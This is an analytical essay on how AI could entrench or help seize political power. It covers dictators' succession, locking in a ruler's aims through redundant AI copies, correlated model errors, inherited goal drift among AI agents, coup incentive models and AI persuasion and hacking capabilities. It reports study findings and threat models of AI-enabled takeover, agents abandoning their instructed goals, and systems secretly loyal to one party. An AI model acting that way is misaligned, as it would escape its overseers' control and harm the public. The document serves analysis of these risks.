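In the last example, a ruler safe from both insiders and the public would stay in power for an average of 84 years. Almost no one who takes power has that long left to live, so old age would usually end the reign first, and the regime would then need a new leader.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the weak point of totalitarian regimes. In essay extracts published by Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. In Caplan's view, succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. He therefore sees great danger in any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

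### How much longer an ageless dictator would rule

An estimate by the futurist Anders Sandberg suggests that ageing matters much less. He used data on past leaders to model a world in which they did not age. The average dictator's time in power rose by only about four years, from around 12, as Forethought reports in its paper on lock-in. Most dictators lose power to the people around them before old age becomes a danger.

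Sandberg's model removes ageing but leaves the other dangers unchanged, so it is a poor guide to a ruler whom AI already protects from those dangers. For a ruler with exactly 30 years left to live, ending ageing would raise the average reign from about 9.6 years to 10 if the yearly risk of removal is 10%, but from about 25 years to about 84 if the risk is 1.2%. Even if the average gain is four years, a few rulers could also gain centuries.

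Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. The best explanations are better medicine and better methods of keeping power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, found that after the Cold War, autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years most often lost power by dying in office. Death accounted for 31% of their exits, compared with 24% for revolts and 10% for coups.

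### What changes when a dictator dies

A dictator's death seldom ends the regime. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studies autocrats who died in office of natural causes. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the two researchers' summary in Good Authority, gives 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, the figures were 43% and 32%.

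Part of this gap comes from differences between the rulers and exits being compared. Autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so their regimes were probably stronger. Many of the other exits were revolts and coups, whose leaders often meant to end the regime. But the 87% is strong evidence that a ruler's death alone rarely brings a regime down.

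Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that when a leader dies, the people who had chosen to support the regime want to keep their privileges, and they can best do so by agreeing quickly on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, power passed smoothly to the prime minister, although the constitution gave it to the chairman of the Senate.

Caplan's argument is mainly about how surviving regimes change, so none of this refutes it. *After Putin* reports that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who ruled for 20 years or more. Some of this easing may be a return to normal, since repression usually increases towards the end of a long reign. Jones and Olken (2004), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths in office to test whether individual leaders affect economic growth. They found the strongest effects in autocracies,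 where growth tended to improve after the leader died.

The reason successors are so often milder is less clear. One contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that ruthless leaders eliminate everyone equally ruthless, so only gentler people are left to take over. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how the reformers rose and attributes Khrushchev's and Deng's victories to prestige, manipulation and coercion. If their colleagues were not choosing reform, it came partly by luck, and another regime might get a harsher successor.

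Some rulers try to control the succession by choosing a relative. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 autocrats who were not monarchs. It found that senior figures in the regime accepted a ruler's son where no party had chosen a leader before. The successor usually came from the party if the ruler had risen through it. Choosing an heir early is risky because the heir can build a following and take over ahead of time, and the choice may anger others who hoped for the job. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he seemed to be preparing the presidency for his wife.

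AI could make succession more dangerous. A ruler who replaced ministers and generals with machines that obeyed one person would remove the people who normally agree on a successor. The machines would also need instructions about whom or what to obey next. Even without AI, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other institutions.

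### How AI might preserve a ruler's aims

Rulers have long been able to leave written instructions, but these don't cover situations the ruler didn't foresee. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a modern technology. In the lock-in paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let a ruler leave behind a mind that could answer such questions.

That mind might be a whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a person's brain. They think a purpose-built AI would probably come sooner. Such an AI could question the ruler at length about how to apply their aims in difficult cases, and store a huge amount of information about them to predict what they would have wanted.

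Whenever the regime faced a hard decision, it would start a fresh copy of this mind, give it the facts and follow its judgement. Other machines would do the daily work and ask the central mind for guidance on unfamiliar problems. Inspectors would only have to confirm that each of these machines was trying to do what the central mind wanted, not that it shared all the ruler's aims.

Forethought describes several ways to stop the aims from changing. Error-correcting codes would repair small faults in storage and computation, and keeping copies in many places would protect against an earthquake or a fire. The regime could often reset working machines to a state it had thoroughly tested. Machines that needed long experience would be supervised by copies with less experience, which would have had less opportunity to change. For important decisions, many copies could process the evidence in different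 orders and then vote.

If the copies still disagreed, the regime could choose an inferior but safe option and keep its machines away from the argument that had caused the disagreement. In the most extreme case, it would halt philosophy and technological progress.

### A worked example of redundancy

Suppose a regime stores its ruler's aims in several separate vaults. Each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage every year. Once a year the regime compares the copies and replaces any that differ from the majority. The aims are lost only if most of the copies suffer damage in the same year. With three copies, the chance of that is

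3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

| Copies | Chance of losing the aims in one year | Chance of losing them within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 26% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.001% |

With nine copies, the chance of losing the aims within a million years would be about 1.2%. Adding two more copies takes few resources and makes failure many times less likely, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their argument solid. They are similarly confident that an institution that already dominated the world could survive natural disasters and suppress its opponents.

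They are less certain that developers could give AI the right aims, or that the AI would keep those aims as it learned. They know of no credible objection that rules out complete stability, but cannot show that they have found every source of change. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant regime would find it easier to make AI loyal than today's developers do. The regime would need only human-level AI and, without competitors, could spend years inspecting a slow, inefficient design. If the problem stayed unsolved while AI grew more powerful, they expect that AI with the wrong aims would end up in charge. The ruler would then lose power, but the population might be no freer.

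### When every copy makes the same mistake

The table assumes that the copies fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for storage devices hundreds of miles apart, but copies of one mind, like the copied guards in the earlier example, may all fail together. If the regime faced one serious dilemma a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misleading every copy, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake within 1,000 years, however many copies it consulted.

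A less extreme correlation also limits what voting can do. It follows from a formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) that *N* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are worth only

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked different small models to make rough numerical estimates, and found a correlation of 0.591 between their errors. Thirty such estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

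Voting among models can even be less accurate than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

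Voting works much better against random mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a method that takes many answers from one model and keeps the most common one. It raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

The lock-in paper recommends voting only to deal with change that is effectively random, and relies on tests and supervision to catch errors that all the copies share. But the supervisors would often be copies of the same system. A regime could use several unrelated designs instead, but it would have to make sure they all understood the ruler's aims in the same way. These experiments all measured mistakes about facts or reasoning. None tested whether models would abandon a ruler together. A shared misunderstanding of the ruler's wishes could also have the same effect as disloyalty.

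### Learning without changing aims

*Drift* is gradual change in the aims of an institution or of the AI running it. An AI that never learned could not respond to a new weapon or a new kind of protest. But learning could also change its aims if its values are like human values, which seem to be closely connected to habits and intuitions that change with experience.

Resetting a machine removes any drift, along with everything useful it has learned. The fresh copy then has to catch up, probably by reading its predecessor's records, and may pick up the predecessor's drift from them. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found something like this in a simulated investment fund. They told AI agents to maximise profit, then sent messages pressing them to favour low-emission companies. All the newer models they tested kept to the original goal for 30 rounds, with only minor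 lapses.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had given in to the pressure. The instructions still called for profit, but several models continued in GPT-4o-mini's direction. Others identified profit as the goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the versions of the experiment.

An AI's drift from its instructions does not have to keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from their instructions in long conversations, and found that the gap levelled off and that reminders made it smaller. A regime could remind its machines of their aims every hour. But a conversation is very short compared with a reign, and reminders would not help if the machines had come to interpret the words differently.

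Situations that the ruler never imagined are harder to deal with. Suppose a dictator orders the machines to keep the dictator's family in power forever. Two centuries later, two branches of the family both claim the throne, and a third wants to hold elections. Even perfect copies of the dictator's mind might disagree about what to do, because the dictator never had a view on the matter. The regime could still choose a tolerable option, such as leaving the present head of the family in place. But enough such decisions could produce a government that its founder would not have recognised, even if no machine had ever malfunctioned.

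### Hanson's doubts about permanence

The economist Robin Hanson objects that living forever does not keep values the same. His Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reviews *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill also argues that AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely too, but their values often change. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". Individual people also change their values during their lives, so a ruler who stopped ageing might do the same.

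Some of these comparisons are weak. Nations change partly because each generation replaces the last, which need not happen to machines. Programmers change software because its owners want it to do new things, and a stored copy of the old version doesn't change. But an unchanged program often stops working when the systems around it change. A regime that could not stop the rest of the world from changing would have to keep updating its machines, and each update could cause drift.

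Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument needs more than immortal AI. Some power would also have to keep its own values stable, take over the world and stop everyone else from changing it. He doubts that one AI system is likely to outgrow all its rivals quickly enough to do this. The lock-in paper's argument requires a dominant institution but not a sudden takeover, because it would also apply if most of the world's powers agreed to set up such an institution.

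### Foreign defeat and foreign examples

Foreign powers have ended some regimes that faced little danger at home. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. In Svolik's count, foreign intervention caused only about 5% of the forced removals of dictators. But if AI protected a ruler from almost every other threat, foreign intervention would make up much more of the remaining risk.

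Other countries can also change a regime without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. He thinks totalitarian states must therefore either keep future leaders away from foreign influence and fall behind their rivals, or let them learn from abroad and risk losing their loyalty.

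AI might ease that dilemma. An AI official could study a foreign factory without envying the people who worked there, if its aims stayed fixed as it learned. The ruler's human heirs could remain isolated while machines kept up with foreign technology. A world government, Caplan's other great fear, would remove the dilemma, because it would have no rival to fall behind and there would be no freer society for anyone to see.

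### One country among several

The dominant institution in the lock-in paper could run loyal machines that far outnumbered people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Forethought expects that price to fall and societies with AGI to become much richer. It also thinks such close surveillance would probably be unnecessary, since the institution would mainly have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

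A single country could do all this within its borders but could not stop a foreign power from building better weapons. If a ruler starts with a 10% yearly risk of forced removal, and foreign intervention accounts for 5% of that risk, the foreign risk is about 0.5% a year. If AI removed every other danger, including old age, the ruler would have an even chance of lasting about 130 years and about a 0.5% chance of lasting 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because AI could change the foreign risk too.

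Competition would also make it harder to prevent drift in the machines' aims. The surest protection is to stop the machines from learning and avoid new technology, but a country that did so would fall behind. If its economy grew one percentage point a year more slowly than a rival's that started at the same size, the rival's would be about twice as large after 70 years. If AI produced a gap of ten points, this would take about seven years. The ruler would have to accept the risk that the machines' aims might change or leave the country without machines that could defend it.

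Foreign governments could also attack the machines directly. A rival state would have much better hackers than a domestic opposition, and one flaw might let it disable or take control of every copy of a system. The lock-in paper names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control would be enough, even for an institution that dominates the world.

A weaker country does not always fall to a stronger one, though. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea and the United States, but the Kim family is still in power. Nuclear weapons now help protect it, because it only has to threaten enough damage to deter an invasion. If deterrence still worked against opponents with advanced AI, a ruler in one country might last for generations without dominating other countries. But if AI let an attacker find and destroy the weapons before they could be used, that protection could disappear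 within a few years.

Rulers might also remove the foreign danger by agreement. Forethought suggests that powers with conflicting aims could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, and arm those systems to do it. Several autocrats could use this to guarantee one another's rule without any of them conquering the world. Each would have to be sure that the systems were not secretly loyal to one of the others, because if they were, every ruler but that one could lose power.

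## How seizing and keeping power affect each other

Seizing power and keeping it affect each other, so AI's effects on the two cannot be fully separated. If plotters expect AI to keep them in power for a very long time, that changes how many people try to seize it, who helps them, and how hard everyone else resists. A leader already in office can also use the same AI tools both to seize power and to keep it.

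### Why accomplices might refuse

Suppose a plotter asks a colonel to join a coup that has a 60% chance of success. Failure would cost the colonel 80 (prison, say), and staying out is worth 20. If the spoils of success are worth 100, joining is worth

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 80) = 28,

so the colonel joins. But if the new ruler will soon give the colonel's job to a machine, the spoils may be worth only 10. Joining is then worth

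(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 80) = −26,

and the colonel refuses. A better plan would not help, because even a coup that was certain to succeed would bring the colonel only 10.

If 100 stands for ten years of pay and privileges, the colonel needs spoils of about 87 to join, and so must expect to enjoy nearly nine of those years. Even a 15% chance of early replacement would keep the colonel out.

Long before AI, plotters had to convince supporters that they would be rewarded after winning. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs captains to win power in battle and then to defeat later challengers. A leader who could replace the captains at no cost would have no reason to pay them after the victory, and captains who understood this would never have fought for that leader. Myerson's solution is a court, where supporters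 meet and learn whether the leader has cheated any of them. If the leader has, they all stop fighting, and the leader falls to the next challenger.

The court protects the captains only as long as the leader needs them again. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year, discounts future income by 10% a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. Captains who take half the revenue and win 90% of the battles leave the ruler with a reign worth

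50 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 417.

If the ruler cheats the captains, they stop fighting, and the ruler keeps the whole 100 a year only until the first challenger arrives. That is worth 100 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 333, so it is better to pay them. But if machines could win half of the battles without the captains, cheating would be worth 500. Even machines much worse than the captains could make cheating worth more than paying. In this example, ignoring their cost, they would only have to win more than 30% of the battles.

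Established rulers would have to give their supporters more because of the same fear. In the usual selectorate model, supporters are unsure of their place only under a challenger. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) also considers supporters who are equally unsure of their place under the present ruler, and finds that the ruler must then give them more. In the earlier example, a ruler who needed 1,000 supporters out of 10,000 candidates had to give them 11% of the revenue. If each supporter also had a 10% chance every year of losing their place to a machine, whoever ruled, the share would rise to about 21%.

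### How a plotter might still recruit people

Accomplices may not foresee that machines will replace them. After every past coup the new ruler still needed officers, so an officer who reasons from experience will expect to be needed too. The plotter may even sincerely promise to keep the officers, then break that promise ten years later when better machines arrive.

The fear of replacement also matters less once a coup is under way. Suppose the new rulers would punish anyone who stayed out with a loss of 60. Staying out would then be worth (0.4 × 20) − (0.6 × 60) = −28, and the colonel would do slightly better to join, even for spoils of 10. The fear therefore does most to stop plotters recruiting their first few allies, who can still refuse safely. In established democracies, those allies are already the hardest to get.

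A plotter could instead pay in advance. If the colonel's family received 46 whatever happened, joining for spoils of 10 would be worth as much to the colonel as staying out. But the colonel could take the money and report the plot.

AI might also make a plotter's promises enforceable. *freeing thucydides*, an essay about rival states, argues that countries fight wars neither side wants partly because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, and that armed AI systems could enforce such agreements. A plotter and a dozen officers might try something similar, using machines that would obey any order from the new ruler except one to exclude the officers from power.

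The officers would have to trust those machines before risking their lives. The essay suggests that rival powers could train the enforcing system together and inspect each other's models, but acknowledges that inspection does not reveal how a model will behave and that one side might sabotage the joint system. Officers plotting in secret would have far less expertise than a great power. Ordinary contracts would be little help. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that individuals may be unable to enforce contracts over future income. Its companion piece, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, therefore predicts that some deals will rely on AI for arbitration and enforcement.

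An enforceable promise would also limit the ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. Machines able to punish a ruler for breaking a promise would be a similar check. A plotter could use them to recruit accomplices, but would then have to give up unchecked rule. A promise of money alone would be easier to keep, since a ruler made rich by AI could easily afford a few hundred generous pensions.

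None of this applies to a plotter who needs no human accomplices. A president whose army already consists largely of obedient machines has hardly anyone to persuade. Progress in AI could therefore make seizing power harder for a time, while plotters still need the help of people who can see that machines will replace them, and then much easier once machines can do the work.

### A longer reign is a larger prize

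In Myerson's model, a ruler who shares nothing and falls to the first challenger has a reign worth

*R* ÷ (*δ* + *λ*),

where *R* is the yearly revenue, *δ* the discount rate and *λ* the yearly rate at which challengers arrive. For such a ruler, *λ* is in effect the hazard of losing power. With a revenue of 100 and a discount rate of 5%, cutting the hazard from 10% to 1% raises the value of the reign from 667 to 1,667. Cutting it again to 0.1% adds only about 18%, because this ruler cares little about income a century away. A more patient ruler, who hoped to live for centuries or to impose an ideology on later generations, might discount the future by only 0.5% a year. For that ruler, the first cut would make the prize seven times as large.

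A larger prize makes riskier attempts worthwhile. If a plotter would lose 3,000 by failing, an attempt to win a prize of 667 is worth making only if its chance of success is above 82%. For a prize of 1,667, the chance needs to be above only 64%. More people would then try, and many of the newcomers would have worse odds, so the success rate of coups could fall while the number of successful coups rose.

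It is uncertain how strongly real plotters respond to the size of the prize. In their study of coups, Baker and colleagues assumed that plotters do respond to it, but did not test this.

The new ruler would also be a target, because a rival who gained control of the AI systems could then rule for just as long. Some of the security that AI provided would therefore be needed to hold off the extra challengers it had attracted.

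Everyone else would also have more to lose. People who expect a junta to last four years may decide to wait it out, but they have much more reason to resist one that could outlive their grandchildren. If a citizen lost 10 a year under a dictatorship, the same cut in the hazard would raise the citizen's total loss from 67 to 167. But a citizen who thinks joining a protest would raise the chance of stopping the coup by one in a thousand can expect to gain only about 0.17, which is not worth much risk of arrest. The people who would lose have to find a way to act together, while the plotter has a stronger individual incentive because he collects the whole prize.

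### Why nearly everyone might fail to stop it

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, discussed this problem in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants power to become extremely concentrated. Ordinary voters would lose by it, and so would most billionaires, politicians and executives of AI companies that had fallen behind. Qureshi argued that these people should be able to stop it because they have money and influence.

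Hadshar replied that today's checks on power developed over centuries among people working at human speed, and that they might not hold if a few actors could add vast amounts of AI labour. A sudden seizure could be over before courts and legislatures responded, especially if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

Confusion could have the same effect over a longer period. Outsiders might not know who had the best models or the most computing power, or what private deals powerful people were making. The powerful could hide their plans, and would have better AI for understanding events than outsiders would. Hadshar doubted that members of the elite could easily tell ordinary corruption and collusion from a change that would permanently take away their power.

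Hadshar mentioned that people could also be distracted by unemployment, the threat of war and disputes over whether AI systems deserve rights. Voters who had lost their jobs might care more about getting larger state payments than about strengthening checks on the government. Some people who could object might accept money instead, since anyone who owned capital could become very rich.

Speed is the most convincing of these reasons in the case of a military coup, because coups have often succeeded before opponents could organise. Distraction is less convincing, since wars and slumps have distracted people in every period and many still defended their institutions. Confusion matters most in a gradual takeover, but Hadshar acknowledged that AI could also make it much easier to check facts and work out what is going on. She expected elites to "fight tooth and nail" if the danger was plain and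 nothing else seemed more urgent. Rules that force AI companies and governments to disclose what systems they have would therefore help resistance even if they didn't restrict the systems.

Wider awareness of the danger could also provoke coups, however. The problem profile by 80,000 Hours warns of a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think others are about to. Suppose a general values a quiet career at 20 and a rival's permanent control at −100, and sees a 50% chance that the rival will take control. Doing nothing is then worth (0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 100) = −40. With the colonel's payoffs, an attempt with only a 30% chance of success is worth (0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 80) = −26. The general therefore attempts a coup, despite preferring a quiet career to either option.

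For much the same reason, a commenter on *freeing thucydides* expected higher stakes to lead to war between states. The essay argues that higher stakes would also give each side more reason to negotiate. Rivals inside a government could negotiate too, but a general who proposed talks would have to admit having considered a coup.

### Using the tools of control to finish an executive coup

In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the legal checks on the office, starting with lawful command of the police, the ministries and the army. Viktor Orbán did this in Hungary without advanced AI, and Davidson told AXRP that Hungary might be the best recent example of a government removing these checks gradually.

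After Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election, each step it took made the next election or court case easier to win. It had won about 53% of the vote and more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution alone. It took sole control of nominations to the Constitutional Court, enlarged the court and limited what it could review. A new constitution, in effect from 2012, ended the Supreme Court president's term early. The government also lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened many senior posts. New electoral rules helped Fidesz keep its two-thirds majority in 2014 with about 45% of the vote. In 2018, friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

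Orbán still lost the April 2026 election, which ended 16 years of Fidesz rule and gave Péter Magyar a majority large enough to amend the constitution. In June the new parliament retroactively limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) reported that by late November the government had also removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court.

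Magyar did much of this with powers that Orbán had created. *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026) describes a system designed to give the government as much power as possible, which the new government turned against the people who built it. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Michaela Hanson, 2026) reports that many Hungarians supported the effort but analysts warned of a backlash. Tools of control can pass to an opponent unless they are loyal to one person. A leader who fears losing an election therefore has a reason to want AI systems that are personally loyal.

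Orbán never completed an executive coup in the sense used here, because an election could still remove him. To stay after losing, a leader needs officials who will falsify or ignore the result and armed people who will confront protesters. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro had such officials and the army's support, and he kept the presidency after the July 2024 election even though the opposition published tallies from most polling stations showing that it had won easily. Obedient machines could give the same help to a leader whose officials and soldiers would refuse.

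They could also help long before that. According to Davidson, a leader who depends on human supporters has to offer a plausible ideology or justification for each step, which limits how openly the leader can grab power. Sania and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, attribute lasting authoritarian rule to a mix of subtle manipulation and targeted repression that starts before opposition has formed. A president can use both while the courts are still independent.

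Suppose a leader must win four elections before removing the last check, and has a 30% chance of losing each one. The chance of completing the executive coup is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If surveillance and control of information cut the chance of losing each election to 10%, the chance of completing the coup rises to about 66%. Tools that make the leader a third as likely to lose each election therefore also make a successful seizure about 2.7 times as likely.

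### Rulers who need no seizure

Autocrats who already hold power can use AI to keep it. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. AI could prolong the rule of many of their governments even if it never helped anyone to seize a state. Davidson thinks that the leaders of China and Russia have already completed half or more of the steps in an AI-enabled executive coup, and could use their existing power to install AI systems loyal to them.

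The remaining steps may be small. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that China's government has gradually increased its control over society and removed the restrictions on its top leader's power. In 2018, for example, it abolished the president's two-term limit. Davidson saw some hope in other powerful people in such countries, who might recognise the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler. He thought refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop its own and sell it to them.

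A secure autocrat also stops other people from seizing power. When officers overthrow a dictator and take over, the dictator's loss of power is also a successful seizure by the officers. If 100 autocrats each faced a 10% yearly risk of forced removal, and insiders caused 68% of removals, as in Svolik's data, insiders would remove about seven rulers a year. If AI prevented nine tenths of these removals, successful insider coups would fall to fewer than one a year. In existing autocracies, AI that protects rulers from their subordinates therefore makes coups by those subordinates less likely to succeed. It could make seizures more common there only by helping people outside the ruler's circle, such as the head of an AI company or a foreign supplier with hidden control of the machines.

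## Which capabilities are arriving first

Whether AI protects today's rulers before it helps anyone replace them depends on which of its abilities arrive first. Eight abilities matter most, and their requirements differ greatly. For example, facial recognition needs cameras and software, while a robot police force needs factories.

| Capability | Helps more with | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
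|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Keeping power | Police in many countries use it | A way to learn what frightened people hide |
| Automated office work | Keeping power, and executive coups | Governments are starting to give routine work to AI | Machines that can take over most officials' decisions |
| Persuasion | Both | AI beats expert humans in text conversations | Large effects outside experiments |
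| Cyber attack | Seizing power | AI finds and exploits software flaws on its own | A way to make people obey |
| Strategic planning | Seizing power | Largely untested in politics | Quick feedback on whether a plan worked |
| Autonomous weapons | Both | Drones can recognise and follow targets, with human operators | Machines that can fight and hold ground alone |
| General-purpose robots | Keeping power | A few do simple work in warehouses and factories | Dexterity and lower costs |
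| AI that maintains and improves itself | Keeping power | AI writes much of its developers' code | Robots for the physical work, and a way to check loyalty |

### Tools that governments already have

Surveillance and office automation have come first because they rely mostly on things governments already own, such as cameras and tax records. A plotter outside the government has no access to those records, so these capabilities mainly help whoever holds office. Forethought argues that AI loyal to a leader and working in government offices could help that leader monitor, censor and target opponents even if no army used it, and that this could eventually lead to an executive coup.

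Better monitoring may make a coup less likely to succeed, but anyone who seizes power anyway inherits the cameras and databases. If the technicians who run them cooperate, the new ruler starts with more protection than earlier coup leaders had.

AI could next direct people's physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes systems that track many workers in real time and adjust plans accordingly. The paper predicts that this will come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it requires better thinking but no new machines. During that period a ruler could do without many managers, lawyers and officials but would still need dockers, nurses and soldiers.

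### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

Researchers have tested persuasion far more thoroughly than most of the other abilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text.

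AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the strongest human group, 56 elite debaters who included four world champions. It did so even though the debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. AI therefore seems to give a plotter something closer to a large staff of well-informed campaigners than a uniquely gifted speaker.

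AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In another of these experiments, it raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behaviour.

In experiments, chatbots persuaded voters less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about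 10 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of AI's persuasive effect remained after a month. In a study of 3,996 Americans, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced the harm, but a ruler who controlled the model could leave that instruction out.

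All these experiments put people into a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In daily life, people can ignore the chatbot or change the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic situation with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved answers to a yes-or-no question by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

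Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) also finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to the technology. Successful covert campaigns would be hard to detect, so this absence is weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment.

Even a small effect could help a president who must keep winning elections to complete an executive coup. If 1% of all voters switched sides, the gap between two candidates would change by two percentage points. But the president would need influence over the chatbots that most voters use, and people may hold firmer views about a president than about an economic policy. A ruler who controlled every chatbot for ten years might have a larger effect than Kalla measured in eight weeks.

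We can't infer much from this about officers during a military coup. They have to judge within hours who is winning, and a wrong guess could put them in prison. The experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, with nothing comparable at stake.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Cyberattack is the capability most likely to help a challenger first, because a few people can use it without rank or an army. Security analysts at SACR judged that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws, could reduce the time between finding a flaw and having a working attack to less than an hour.

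Repairs take much longer, since somebody has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic expected that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

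Delays in repairing software flaws give attackers an opening, though a cyber attack alone cannot make officials or soldiers obey. The delays also help governments, whose security services can use the same flaws to read opponents' phones. A challenger's advantage would be greatest in the months after a new model appeared, but only if the challenger had it before the state did.

### Why strategic planning may come later

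Strategic planning would help a plotter choose allies, time each move and respond to setbacks. On AXRP, Davidson expected it to arrive later than coding and mathematics because it is harder to train. A computer can immediately check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and the model can learn from the result. But the results of a political plan depend on a complicated society and may take years to appear.

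AI can learn something from the history in its training data, but Davidson thought its lessons were much less direct than the examples of persuasion. There are also few coup attempts to learn from, with only 491 since 1950 in Powell and Thyne's dataset, and nobody can rerun one with a different plan. Davidson suggested that developers might combine history with simple artificial environments and attempts to achieve things in the real world.

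Results in 2026 broadly fit this prediction. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare test of whether this progress carries over to tasks that are hard to check, because researchers can compare experimental results with real life. The comparison so far suggests that high scores in a simulated political crisis could also exaggerate what AI would achieve in a real one.

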